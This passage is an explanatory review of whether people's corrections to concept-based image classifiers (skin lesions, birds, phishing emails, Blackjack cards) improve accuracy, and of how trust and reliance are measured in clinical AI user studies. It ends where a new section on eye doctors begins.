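Some decisions require every condition on a list to hold. For example, a patient may qualify for a treatment only if she meets all the criteria. Skirzyński and colleagues studied this kind of decision with Sudoku puzzles. A completed board is valid if each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks contains every digit from 1 to 9 once, so the model has 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. The model had to keep its accuracy at 99% and could leave uncertain boards to a person, who then checked some of the concepts.

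Small error rates add up quickly under such a rule. On clear images, the model got 97.5% of concepts right, but a quarter of the boards had at least one wrong concept. On blurrier images, it got 92.3% right, and 59% of the boards had at least one wrong concept. Similarly, a person who checks all 27 concepts of a valid board, with a 1% chance of error on each, will report at least one false violation 24% of the time. A single mistake is less serious on an invalid board, because the invalid boards in the benchmark break at least two rules.

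Checking every concept wasn't always worth the effort, even though the simulated person in this test never made a mistake. Skirzyński and colleagues measured work saved as the share of boards the model handled minus the share of concepts the person checked. On clear images, the plain model saved 79.8% of the work with no checks, 81.9% with up to three checks per uncertain board, and 74.5% when all 27 concepts were checked. These figures varied a lot between runs, so their order could be partly due to chance. But about 42% of the uncertain boards stayed too uncertain to classify even after the person had checked every concept, which suggests that many of the later checks gained nothing.

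### A finding that isn't on the list

Corrections cannot add a concept that the model lacks. To show this, Skirzyński and colleagues gave the robots ten different foot shapes, five pointy and five flat, but used only six in the training images. They replaced the single concept for pointy or flat feet with six concepts, one for each shape that annotators would have seen.

In the test images, 40% of robots had one of the other four shapes. The correct answer to all six questions about such a robot is "no", so the model can't tell from the answers whether its feet are pointy. With every concept correct, the model was right on 77% of these robots and 92% of the others. When it had the original concept for feet, it was right on 91% and 93%. Correcting every concept in the incomplete list raised overall accuracy from 77.6% to 85.7%, still below the 88% of the network without concepts.

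The missing elbows probably also help explain why the model scored only 92% with perfect corrections in the main experiment, since a model that knew every feature would have scored 99%. In a clinic, a rare form of a disease could cause the same problem as the unfamiliar foot. The user may see that something is odd, but she can only enter that the listed findings are absent, so she has to override the diagnosis, as with the mole that bled.

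### Corrections that erase information

A correction replaces the encoder's score for a concept with a fixed value for "present" or "absent", so any other information in the score is lost. In the skin example, the raw scores of 0.9, 0.35 and 0.48 gave a risk of 43%. If a user agrees with all three readings and the software enters them as 1, 0 and 0, the risk falls to 27%. Some of the lost information is reasonable uncertainty about the veil and the streaks. In a trained model, a correction can also erase leakage, the extra information about the diagnosis described earlier in the knee X-ray example.

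Skirzyński and colleagues tested for leakage by correcting models with their own answers. They replaced each predicted concept score with its rounded value, present or absent, so no finding changed. The plain model trained on accurate concept labels lost no accuracy. They also trained three versions on concepts labelled by CLIP, software that scores how well a picture matches a text. On the robots the program selected for correction, these models lost 5 to 11 points of accuracy when corrected with their own answers, and 5 to 15 points when corrected with the true values. Most of the loss therefore came from replacing the scores at all.

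The test can't show how much of the loss is due to leakage in the strict sense. Rounding also removes ordinary uncertainty, and in these three models the replacements were unusually high or low scores, which may have pushed the predictions too far. Whatever the cause, a user's correct input makes the model's predictions worse.

Correcting a model's concepts can also lower its accuracy on medical images. On Derm7pt, a dermoscopy dataset with seven concepts, a model trained on clinicians' labels started at 69.0% accuracy. Perfect correction of one concept raised this to 72.5%, and of five to 83.8%. A model that used CLIP instead of clinicians' labels started at 69.7%, but fell to 62.4% after one perfect correction and 60.0% after two, and was back at 68.8% after all seven. The two models had similar accuracy before correction, but a hurried user who corrected only one or two concepts in the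 second would leave its accuracy near its lowest.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a similar dip. Models whose encoder and label predictor were trained jointly on unrounded scores lost accuracy partway through a series of perfect corrections, which the paper attributes to leakage. When training limited how much extra information the scores could carry, accuracy rose steadily with each group of corrected concepts.

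A correct final answer can hide wrong concepts. Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, covered the relevant parts of a bird in a photograph. The scores for several of the affected concepts went up, and two of the four concepts they display were wrong, but the model still named the right species. This is only one example, but a user who corrected the wrong concepts in such a case could make the final answer wrong.

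### Concept embeddings and their price

An earlier design made models more tolerant of wrong corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, replaced the single score for each concept with two lists of numbers, or embeddings, both computed from the image. One, c⁺, stands for the concept being present and the other, c⁻, for its being absent. The model mixes them according to the probability p that the concept is present:

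c = p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻.

Marking the concept as present sets p to 1, so the label predictor receives only c⁺. To prepare the model for such corrections, the training program corrected each concept with probability 1/4.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues deliberately entered wrong values, using photographs of birds and of celebrities' faces. Unlike plain concept models, their model lost little accuracy after a few mistakes, but it got worse as the number of mistakes grew. They suggest that the embedding for the wrong answer still contains useful information about the image.

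The same feature limits how much a right correction can help. In the robot test with the true concepts, correcting everything perfectly raised the embedding model from 84.2% to 89.2%, while the plain model reached 92.0%. With the 80%-accurate expert, the embedding model scored 85.4% after up to one correction and 84.6% after all of them, so her correct answers hardly helped, though her mistakes did no net harm.

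Agreeing with the model was also risky. When Skirzyński and colleagues entered the embedding model's own answers as corrections, its accuracy on the robots concerned fell by 16 points. If the software treats a confirmed finding as a correction, a user could make the prediction worse by ticking findings she agrees with.

Embeddings were more useful when the list of concepts was incomplete. With the six foot shapes, the embedding model scored 85.8% without corrections, compared with 77.6% for the plain model, and it stayed ahead after the expert's corrections. Embeddings may suit tasks where the developers doubt that their list is complete and expect few corrections. The plain design seems preferable when the list is complete and users often know better than the model.

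### Faulty labels in training

Wrong labels in the training data can also limit what even perfect corrections achieve. Park and colleagues flipped concept labels at random before training models to tell 200 bird species apart. They also changed some of the species labels, but the wrong concept labels caused nearly all of the damage.

| Labels flipped in training | Concepts right | Species right without corrections | Species right with all concepts corrected |
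|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

With 40% of the labels flipped, a user who corrected every concept perfectly would still do worse than the cleanly trained model did on its own. The label predictor had learned the wrong weights and would apply them to the corrected values, much as the skin classifier did with the correct entry "scar". For one species of sparrow, informative concepts such as a grey back lost most of their weight, and irrelevant ones gained some.

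When Park and colleagues deliberately entered a few wrong corrections, models trained on clean labels lost little accuracy, while those trained with some labels flipped lost much more. A different training method, which favours solutions that still work well when the model is changed slightly, recovered only a little of the lost accuracy. With 20% of labels flipped, it raised accuracy without corrections from 50.4% to 54.2%.

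Few medical datasets are likely to have 40% of their labels wrong, and their errors aren't random. In SkinCon, for example, annotators probably missed redness mainly on dark skin. Such errors could have little effect on average accuracy but a large effect on the patients concerned. The effect of wrong labels also depends on the task. In a similar test with 50 kinds of animals, flipping 20% of the labels lowered accuracy only from 86.5% to 82.3%.

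Where doctors agree on how findings determine a diagnosis, developers can write that rule into the model instead of having the model learn it. Skirzyński and colleagues tried this on the Sudoku boards, after flipping up to 30% of the labels that said whether a board was valid. The model with the known rule lost no accuracy, one that learned the rule lost about 5 points, and a network without concepts lost about 20. Writing in the rule protects the step from findings to diagnosis against wrong diagnosis labels, but an encoder trained on wrong concept labels would still make mistakes.

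### New hospitals, new images

Even a well-trained model may be used on images unlike those it was trained on, a problem known as distribution shift. In *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, He, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a concept-based skin classifier on one collection of photographs and tested it on another with more varied skin tones and uncommon diseases. Its accuracy fell from 75.3% to 65.7%. The accuracy of one of their white blood cell classifiers fell from 99.8% to 80.3% on images from one new source and to 37.4% on images from another.

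The break-even rule implies that corrections should be more useful in such places. If a model's accuracy on a concept drops from 95% to 75%, the required ratio drops from 19 to 3, and even the hurried user described above would improve the model's accuracy. But she, like the model, has to recognise the findings in unfamiliar images. He, Tang and colleagues say that correcting concepts on shifted medical images often takes specialist knowledge and doesn't consistently help, though they did not test this with users.

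With the blood cell images, even a truthful correction could lead to a wrong prediction. Laboratories stain their samples differently, so the cell bodies were mostly blue in the training images but pink in those from one of the other sources. A technician who correctly enters "pink" may give the label predictor a value that meant something else in the training data.

Models that pass on extra information from the image may be even harder to correct. According to *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026), earlier research found that models which let such information bypass the concepts do much worse on noisy inputs. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) studies the same problem. With concept embeddings, for example, both c⁺ and c⁻ are computed from the unfamiliar image, so choosing the right one doesn't remove the distortion, whereas a plain model uses the same number for "present" in every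 hospital.

When a new scanner or stain causes the same error in case after case, fixing the error once makes more sense than relying on every user to catch it. He, Tang and colleagues used a few labelled images from the new source to find the concepts that had become unreliable, then switched some of them off and doubled the scores of others for all later images. With four images per class, this raised the skin classifier's accuracy on the new photographs from 65.7% to 70.3% and lowered its accuracy on the old ones by less than a point. Retraining the classifier on eight images per class gave 69.7% accuracy on the new photographs but lowered its accuracy on the old ones from 75.3% to 61.4%.

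## Do people's concept corrections improve decisions?

The evidence that people's concept corrections improve decisions is weak. In the user studies described here, people who could change a model's concepts were on average hardly more accurate than people who could only look at them, and sometimes less accurate. Many participants never changed a concept. Those who did often scored higher, but they chose to make changes, so they may have been more careful or skilled to begin with. The clearest benefit appeared in a task where the model often got its concepts wrong and replacing them with the true values would have corrected its answers.

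### Dermatology clinicians with ten images

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology, some of them trainees, to diagnose ten photographs from SkinCon. Each photograph showed either a melanoma or a seborrhoeic keratosis, a common harmless growth. The screen displayed the model's diagnosis and its scores for 22 concepts, which the clinicians could change with sliders from 0 to 1. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the image areas that had influenced each concept score.

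The model was right on 88.5% of its test images but on only seven of the ten in the study, so the clinicians had errors to find. Seven of the 12 clinicians made 93 changes, and two people apparently made almost 60 of those. The seven who made changes diagnosed 78.6% of images correctly (55 of 70), compared with 78.0% (39 of 50) for the five who made none. A difference this small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46), and a study of 12 people could have missed a much larger one.

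Both groups did better than the model alone. But nobody diagnosed the images without the model, so the study can't show whether the model helped. The clinicians reported giving its predictions little weight.

Furby and colleagues counted 48 of the 93 changes as error corrections, meaning that the clinician moved a slider only once for that image and left it near 0 or 1. In the other 45, the clinician chose an intermediate value or moved the same slider repeatedly, perhaps to see how the diagnosis would change. The group with heat maps made only 11 changes, none of them error corrections, but was more accurate than the other group (81.7% against 75.0%). With six people in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

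The changes generally improved the concepts' accuracy or left it unchanged, but they did not make the model's diagnoses more accurate. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the diagnosis. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model relied on different concepts from those the clinicians considered important. If so, a dermatologist could correct the findings she would use herself without changing the diagnosis. Some of the changes were also experiments, so there was no reason to expect them to improve the diagnosis.

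### Does lower agreement mean better calibration?

Furby and colleagues also argue that making corrections helped clinicians trust the model about as much as its accuracy warranted. On the 32 occasions when a clinician changed at least one concept for an image, the clinician's diagnosis matched the model's original one 65.6% of the time, close to the model's accuracy of 70%. On the 88 occasions when the clinician changed no concepts, the diagnoses matched 81.8% of the time, well above the model's accuracy, which Furby and colleagues interpret as over-trust.

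But people have most reason to correct a model when they already disagree with it. Suppose a clinician makes up her mind from the photographs alone and disagrees with the model on three of the ten. She then moves sliders for those three and, out of curiosity, for three others. She agrees with the model on half of the six images she adjusted and on all four of the others, even though the adjustments had no effect on her decisions.

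An agreement rate that matches the model's accuracy also doesn't show that clinicians' trust is calibrated. A clinician who agrees with a 70%-accurate model on seven of ten images may be accepting all three of its errors and rejecting three of its correct answers, which would leave her with only four correct diagnoses. The 70% is also the model's accuracy across all ten images. If clinicians mostly made changes where the model was wrong, its accuracy in those cases was lower, and 65.6% agreement could still have been too high.

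Furby and colleagues also report that clinicians' agreement with the model rose from 65.6% to 78.1% after corrections. The higher figure counts a match with any diagnosis the model gave at any point. With two possible diagnoses, a clinician who moves the sliders until the model has given both is certain to match one. Agreement with the model's final diagnosis was still 65.6%.

### Blackjack with a good model and a worse one

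In a second experiment, Furby and colleagues had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play 15 games of Blackjack. In every game but the first, a model suggested a move based on the cards. Its concepts were facts about the cards, such as the total value of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. The researchers counted a move as correct if it matched a published strategy guide, whether or not the player won.

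Half of the players had a model that chose the right move for 98.9% of test images. The other half had a model that was right for 81.3%, because the researchers had trained it on cards with differently drawn aces and sevens. Each half contained four groups of 13 people, and the groups saw different amounts of information.

| What players saw | Correct moves with the 98.9% model | Correct moves with the 81.3% model |
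|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Concepts they could change: players who changed none | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Concepts they could change: players who changed some | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| The same with heat maps: players who changed none | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| The same with heat maps: players who changed some | 83.4% | 86.6% |

Players who saw the concepts but could not change them played better than those who saw only the suggested move, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.042, one-sided test). Changing concepts was associated with better play only with the less accurate of the two models, and the difference across both models was not significant.

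In the experiment, players' changes tended to make the better model's suggestions less accurate, while the other model's suggestions stayed as accurate or improved. This fits the break-even rule. The better model had 99.8% of its concepts right, so changes would help only if players were about 550 times as likely to change a wrong value as a right one. The other model had 96.4% right, which lowers the required ratio to about 27. Its errors should also have been easy to see, since anyone who plays cards can recognise an ace or a seven.

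The gap of almost 9 points in the table (84.3% against 75.7%) probably overstates the effect of the changes, because the players who used the sliders may have been better or keener than the rest. Only 23 of the 52 players who could change concepts did so, on a total of 60 moves in the group's 728 games with the model.

Many players would have done better to follow the more accurate model. Even the best group reached only 91.0%, well below the model's 98.9% on its test images. Players may have had their own ideas about how to play, as Furby and colleagues point out, or may not have known how good the model was.

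### Phishing emails and sparrows

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) report two much larger experiments with members of the British public. They criticise the Blackjack study for its small groups and its sliders, because it is unclear what 0.6 means for a card that is either an ace or not. Their own participants clicked a box to switch a concept between "detected" and "not detected".

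In the first experiment, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. The model's six concepts included time pressure, a request for a reply and an invitation to open an attachment. In the second, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed, using concepts such as a striped chest and a white throat. Bogani and colleagues expected judging emails to be more familiar and the birds' features to be easier to judge objectively. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently, they agreed 90% of the time on the birds and 74% on the emails.

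The researchers assigned participants to one of four kinds of support, mostly at random. Each person classified ten items, and the model got exactly eight of them right. Participants received no feedback, but the five most accurate people in each condition won £5.

| Task | No model | Prediction only | Prediction and concepts | Concepts they could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
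| Birds | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

In the email task, all three kinds of support improved accuracy, with no significant differences between them. In the bird task, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without the model, but they did not do significantly better than those who saw only its prediction. In both tasks, people who saw the concepts scored slightly above the 80% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer.

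Seeing the model's concepts seems to have helped some people reject its wrong answers, even without correcting the concepts. On the emails the model misclassified, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its prediction (p = 0.047). Someone who sees that the model has missed an obvious warning sign can override its prediction without a tool for correcting concepts.

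In the bird experiment, Bogani and colleagues excluded 38% of the people they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks. Many more people failed these checks in the group without the model (130) than in the group that could change the model's concepts (9). To keep the groups similar in size, the researchers stopped assigning people at random after the first 400. The results were the same when they analysed only those 400, but the exclusions may still have left more attentive people in some groups than in others.

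### Did changing the concepts cause the improvement?

About a third of the people who could change concepts never did (31 of 87 with emails and 30 of 86 with birds). When Bogani and colleagues excluded them from the bird results, the group's accuracy rose from 83% to 86%. This was significantly higher than the 79% accuracy among people who saw only the prediction, but only barely (p = 0.049).

Self-selection could bias this comparison. In the group that could make changes, the researchers excluded people who made none. They could not exclude similar people from the other groups, where nobody could make changes. If people who never clicked a box were also less attentive, excluding them would raise that group's accuracy even if clicking boxes had no effect.

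Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the whole result, because excluding the same kind of people did not produce a comparable improvement with emails. Their own estimates weaken this reply. Compared with people who had no model, the odds of a right answer in the email task were 1.65 times as high for the full group and 2.04 times as high after excluding people who made no changes, a rise of 24%. In the bird task, the ratio rose from 1.98 to 2.69, or 36%. So the exclusion seems to have raised accuracy in both tasks, although changing concepts had no measurable benefit with emails. One would expect this if the excluded people were less careful.

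Better evidence comes from comparing different images judged by the same people. Among participants who changed at least one concept during the bird experiment, the odds of a right answer were almost three times as high on images where they made a change as on images where they made none. This estimate accounts for some people being more accurate overall and some images being easier, but it can't rule out that people made changes mainly when they happened to see a bird's features clearly and would probably have been right anyway.

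Comparing the full groups helps check this, because people were randomly assigned either to be able to change concepts or only to see them. Across everyone in the group that could change concepts, accuracy was 88% on bird images where they did so and 79% on the rest. If the changes caused that whole gap, this group should have been about 4 points more accurate than the group that could only see concepts. It was 1 point more accurate, though the experiment was not precise enough to rule out a 4-point benefit. Even if the 65% of people who made changes produced all of that extra point, their own gain would be only about 1.5 points.

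Those who made changes also remained vulnerable to the model's errors. They correctly identified 65% of the birds it misclassified, compared with 60% for the full group. Judging from the reported averages, people without the model were right on about 69% of these birds. Bogani and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy of those who made changes mainly to these cases. But the model misclassified only two of the ten images, so the 5-point difference there adds 1 point to the average, while the 2-point difference on the other eight (91% compared with 89%) adds 1.6.

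### Why corrections helped more with birds

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept models help most when people find the task hard and the concepts easy to identify. People found the bird task harder than the email task and its concepts easier to identify, so the experiments can't separate the effects of these two conditions. The tasks also differed in how much a correct change to a concept could achieve.

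The bird model classified 81.4% of its 59 test images correctly using its own concepts, and its label predictor classified all of them correctly using the true concept values. Perfect correction could therefore have added almost 19 points. The email model was right on 92.3% of test emails using its own concepts and about 93% using the true ones, so perfect correction would have added less than a point to its average accuracy. The emails in the experiment included more of the model's failures than that test set did, so there may have been more to gain from correcting them. Still, a developer could have measured how much perfect correction would add before recruiting any participants.

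The bird model also made many more concept errors for users to fix than the email model. It got only about 61% of concept values right on the test photographs of the two sparrows, compared with about 90% on the test emails. These figures follow from the precision and recall that Bogani and colleagues report for each concept.

### How often people changed right and wrong concepts

With emails, participants changed 22% of the concept values that were wrong and 9% of those that were right. With birds, they changed 33% and 5%. In the notation of the break-even rule derived earlier, these are estimates of d and w. Rearranging the rule in terms of a, the model's accuracy on the concepts, gives

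a < d / (d + w).

People who made changes at the email rates would improve a model's concept predictions only if its accuracy on them was below about 71% (0.22 / 0.31). At the bird rates, its accuracy would have to be below about 87% (0.33 / 0.38).

The bird model's concepts were 61% accurate, well below its threshold, while the email model's were 90% accurate, well above its own. At the observed rates, changes would raise concept accuracy to about 71% for birds and lower it to about 84% for emails. This could help explain why people who changed concepts did better with birds but not with emails.

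These calculations are only illustrative. The instructions invited participants to change concepts to see whether the model's answer would change, so the 9% and 5% include some changes that were experiments rather than mistakes. Bogani and colleagues describe the rates as shares of concepts in one place and shares of trials in another. They also chose clear photographs for the experiment, and the model probably made fewer concept errors on these than on its test images. Even the researchers often disagreed about the emails, so some changes counted as wrong may have been reasonable.

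An average threshold also hides concepts that are well worth correcting. The email model found only 7% of requests to open an attachment, but it was right about that concept 94% of the time because few emails contained such a request. A reader who marked this concept as present whenever she saw a clear request would have corrected many errors and made few new ones.

Real users' rates also differed from those of the simulated users. The simulated expert in the robot test had a ratio of 4. Participants had ratios of about 2.4 with emails and 6.6 with birds, so they were less selective than the expert with emails and more selective with birds. But they left most errors in place, whereas the expert fixed 80% of those the program asked about. This is partly because some participants never made a change. Without them, participants would have changed about half of the wrong bird concepts, and the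 ratio would stay the same because these people add nothing to either rate.

### Did the ability to correct change trust?

Being able to change concepts did not clearly make people trust a model more. Bogani and colleagues gave everyone who had used a model an eight-item questionnaire and found no significant difference in overall trust between the groups. However, people who changed at least one concept agreed less strongly that the system could do the task better than a novice. Their median rating on a seven-point scale was 3.5 for emails and 4 for birds, compared with 4 and 5 among people who saw only the prediction.

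That loss of trust was not justified, because the model was more accurate than novices working without it. It was right on 80% of the items, while they were right on 76% of the emails and 73% of the birds. Seeing wrong concepts may have made the model look worse than it was. People who were already sceptical may also have been more inclined to make changes.

An exploratory analysis of the bird experiment suggests that wrong concepts can lead people to reject a correct prediction. As concept errors increased, people who could only look at the concepts seemed to follow the model's correct predictions less often, while those who could change the concepts did not. The difference between the groups was just significant (p = 0.042), but the decline in the first group was not significant by itself. If the effect is real, letting people fix a wrong concept may stop them from dismissing the whole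 model because of it.

With birds, people who could change concepts were more confident in their own answers than people without a model (a median of 4 against 3 on a scale from 0 to 6). With emails, confidence did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

Furby and colleagues mostly inferred trust from how often people agreed with the model, which measures reliance rather than belief. They also asked participants to rate the model's explanations. Clinicians' ratings averaged 0.68 out of 1, about normal for that questionnaire, and were almost the same whether or not the clinicians had made changes. The Blackjack players gave their highest average rating, 0.78, to the accurate model whose concepts they could see but not change. Players who saw only that model's suggested moves gave it an average of 0.74, so seeing the concepts made little difference to the ratings.

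### Newer medical studies

Several medical papers from 2026 test concept correction, but only with perfect corrections. *NeRD* (2026) describes its test on Derm7pt's skin images as a clinician intervention, although a program made the corrections. Accuracy rose from 80.8% to 85.8%. The program made an average of 2.3 corrections per case in 73 cases, all of which the model had misdiagnosed. A clinician would not know which diagnoses were wrong, and because the program changed only those cases, it could not spoil a correct diagnosis.

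Ma and Gilhuijs likewise used a program to replace only the concepts that were wrong. The area under the curve rose by 0.139 for lung nodules, but only by 0.034 for breast calcifications and 0.011 for breast masses. They acknowledge that this assumes someone already knows which concepts are wrong, and they leave tests with radiologists to future work. *TRACE* (2026), a model that uses brain scans to classify how a tumour is responding to treatment, has concepts that a specialist could measure. In one example, correcting two tumour volumes changed the model's output from a complete response to the correct answer, a growing tumour.

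*When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to clinical practice, because a radiologist and a sonographer described breast ultrasound images specifically for use as concepts, and a more senior reader settled their disagreements. But a program entered the final descriptions as corrections, so the experts never saw the model's output or decided what to change.

Lai and colleagues' results also matter for anyone planning a study with users, because even accurate corrections sometimes made the prediction worse. They measured the harm from those corrections separately from the benefit of the others. They also compared two ways of training a model, one of which aimed to limit the damage from the worst correction. This method reduced harm, but it reduced the benefit by more in all 21 comparisons.

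An easy way to reduce the harm from users' corrections is to make the model respond less to them. Suppose one correction lowers a model's error by 0.5 and another raises it by 0.1, for a net benefit of 0.4. A model that responds half as strongly would reduce the harm to 0.05, but it would also reduce the net benefit to 0.2. The less responsive model would still look better in a user study that counted only the decisions made worse by corrections.

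### No deadline, and still few corrections

Neither Furby and colleagues nor Bogani and colleagues report a time limit, so their experiments don't show how well people correct concepts under time pressure. Even without a reported deadline, 5 of the 12 clinicians, 29 of the 52 Blackjack players and about a third of Bogani and colleagues' participants made no changes when they could have.

The clinicians also made fewer changes as they worked through the ten images. Furby and colleagues think the clinicians were learning how the model worked and no longer needed to experiment, but the fading novelty of the sliders may explain some of the decline. In the Blackjack experiment, people kept making about two changes per move when the model had misread the cards, which suggests they had not simply lost interest.

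A hurried clinician would probably make even fewer changes, which could raise or lower accuracy. If she skipped only experimental and doubtful changes, w would fall faster than d, and her remaining changes would be more likely to help. If she stopped looking at the image closely, she would miss more of the model's errors, and her remaining changes might be less accurate too. A study could distinguish these two cases by giving some people a deadline and recording, for each concept, whether the model was right and whether the user changed it.

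## What do trust and usability require of a correctable diagnostic aid?

People need to trust a correctable aid enough to use it, but not so much that they stop checking it. Questionnaires on trust and usability can't show whether doctors still check a system, because a doctor can like it and still accept its errors. In a study of 116 clinicians, described below, seeing the findings behind a model's melanoma diagnosis raised trust and confidence but did not clearly improve accuracy. A later study with eye tracking found a small improvement. Neither study let clinicians correct anything, so both are evidence about how clinicians read a model's findings, which they must do before they can correct them.

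### The same trust with different results

Trust is what a user believes about a model, and reliance is how she uses its output. Trust is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right on the cases at hand. In the invented example below, four doctors each make 100 yes-or-no diagnoses with the same model, which is right on 80 cases and wrong on 20. A doctor who rejects its advice chooses the other diagnosis.

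| Doctor | Trust (1 to 10) | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Cases agreed with the model | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| B | 8 | 64 | 16 | 80 | 68 |
| C | 8 | 76 | 4 | 80 | 92 |
| D | 5 | 70 | 5 | 75 | 85 |

Doctors B and C report the same trust in the model and agree with it equally often, but C gets 24 more diagnoses right. B rejects a fifth of the model's correct advice and a fifth of its incorrect advice, and would do better by accepting all of it. D trusts the model least but does better than A, who trusts it completely.

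As with the break-even rule for corrections, a doctor does better than the model only if she rejects more wrong advice than right advice. C rejects 16 wrong answers and 4 right ones, while B rejects 4 wrong answers and 16 right ones. Readers can't tell whether doctors meet this condition if a study reports only trust or only overall agreement. Even the shares of right and wrong advice that doctors accept are imperfect measures of reliance, because a doctor may have reached the same diagnosis without the model.

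### What questionnaires measure

In trust questionnaires, users either give a single rating or say how much they agree with several statements, such as that the system does the task better than a novice. In the 116-clinician study, participants rated their trust in the AI's decision from 1 to 10 after each image. Their ratings averaged 7.55 when they agreed with the diagnosis and 4.8 when they disagreed. The rating therefore partly measures whether the doctor and the software reached the same answer, so it can be high even when both are wrong.

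The most common usability questionnaire, the System Usability Scale, has ten statements on topics such as ease of use and needless complexity, and produces a score from 0 to 100. None of the statements is about whether the user's decisions were right. Questionnaires about explanations usually cover whether they were clear, detailed enough and useful. An explanation could score well on all three even if it described a finding that isn't there. The dermatology clinicians tested by Furby and colleagues gave a model's explanations normal ratings, although correcting the model's concepts did not make its diagnoses more accurate.

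Such questionnaires can help explain why people avoid a tool, which matters when so many users never correct anything. But it is a mistake to treat a higher rating as a benefit in itself, as Olawade and colleagues do when they list increased clinician trust, alongside better accuracy and fewer errors, among the advantages of keeping a human in the loop. Trusting the tool more would help doctor B only because he is so bad at choosing what to reject.

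### Melanoma findings shown to 116 clinicians

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) introduces software that first looks for named findings in a dermoscopy image, such as grey patterns or white lines. It reports a melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma findings and a harmless mole otherwise. If a correction button let users remove a melanoma finding, removing one of two would change the diagnosis, but removing one of four would not.

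The participants were 82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 residents and a nurse consultant in skin cancer screening, so the results are weak evidence about family doctors. Each judged the same 15 images (one of them a repeat) in three rounds at least two weeks apart. They worked without the AI in the first round, saw its diagnosis in the second, and saw its diagnosis and findings in the third. The AI described each finding in words and outlined it on the image.

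| | No AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy (average for melanomas and moles) | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1 to 10) | – | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Trust in the AI's decision (1 to 10) | – | 6.7 | 7.0 |

The AI's diagnosis improved accuracy. Adding the findings made no significant difference to accuracy (P = 0.34), but confidence and trust rose significantly. Chanda and colleagues report increases of 12% and 18%, but the averages in the table, calculated from their figures for smaller groups of images, rose by only about 3.5%. They probably averaged the percentage change for each image, which exaggerates increases. If a doctor's trust goes from 4 to 8 on one image and from 8 to 4 on another, her average stays the same, but the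 average percentage change is +25%.

More worryingly, participants trusted the software no less when its findings rested on weak evidence. In the third round, the software showed whether the evidence for its findings was strong or weak, and average trust was 6.95 when it was strong and 6.96 when it was weak. If the software was less accurate on the images with weak evidence, as one would expect, calibrated users would have trusted it less on those images.

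The published figures also give a rough estimate of how well participants used the advice. The software had a balanced accuracy of 81% on its test images, half of which were melanomas. If it was equally accurate on the images each participant saw, then for every 100 images, participants caught about 6 of its errors but rejected about 14 of its correct diagnoses when they could see the findings, compared with about 7 and 16 when they could not. In both rounds, they would have scored higher by accepting every diagnosis.

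That score does not measure harm to patients. If a participant called a melanoma a mole that should be removed, the answer counted as wrong, although the patient would still have had the operation. The rounds also always came in the same order, so practice could explain part of any improvement between them.

Participants who rarely used dermoscopy did best of all groups when they saw only the diagnosis, and lost the most accuracy when they also saw the findings. Those who regularly took part in scientific discussions about dermoscopy gained more from the findings. The overall correlation with experience was weak (0.2), but it fits the idea that a list of findings helps people who already know what the terms mean.

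### The eye-tracking study

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested a newer version of the software with 76 dermatologists, who each judged 16 images. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% when they saw only the software's diagnosis and 82.7% when they also saw an explanation (P = 0.013). The gain is equivalent to less than half an extra correct diagnosis per person. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

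The researchers suggest several reasons why this study found a significant gain and the earlier one did not. The software was more accurate, participants no longer had to rate their trust and confidence, and the screen displayed only the finding the model was most confident about. Hurried users may also do better with one finding that is likely to be right than with a long list. But the study did not test these reasons separately. All the dermatologists also completed the round without explanations first, and no group saw the diagnosis alone twice, so they may have done better simply because it was their second attempt. The gain did not depend on experience, this time measured in years.

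In the redesigned software, correcting a finding would not change the diagnosis. The older version derived its diagnosis from the findings, whereas the newer one predicts both in parallel, which let it learn from images that nobody had labelled with findings. The two versions could look the same on screen, so a hospital has to ask the developer how the diagnosis is calculated, or change a few findings and see whether the diagnosis changes.

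Cameras recorded the dermatologists' fixations, the moments when their eyes rested on one point. When the AI gave only a diagnosis, they averaged 14.2 fixations on images where they agreed with it and 19.6 where they disagreed. When it also gave explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. Disagreement may have made the dermatologists look harder, or difficult images may have caused both the disagreement and the extra looking. The images where they agreed, which they looked at less on average, include those that both they and the AI got wrong. On images the AI got wrong, explanations did not significantly change how much the dermatologists looked.

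### What eye doctors asked for

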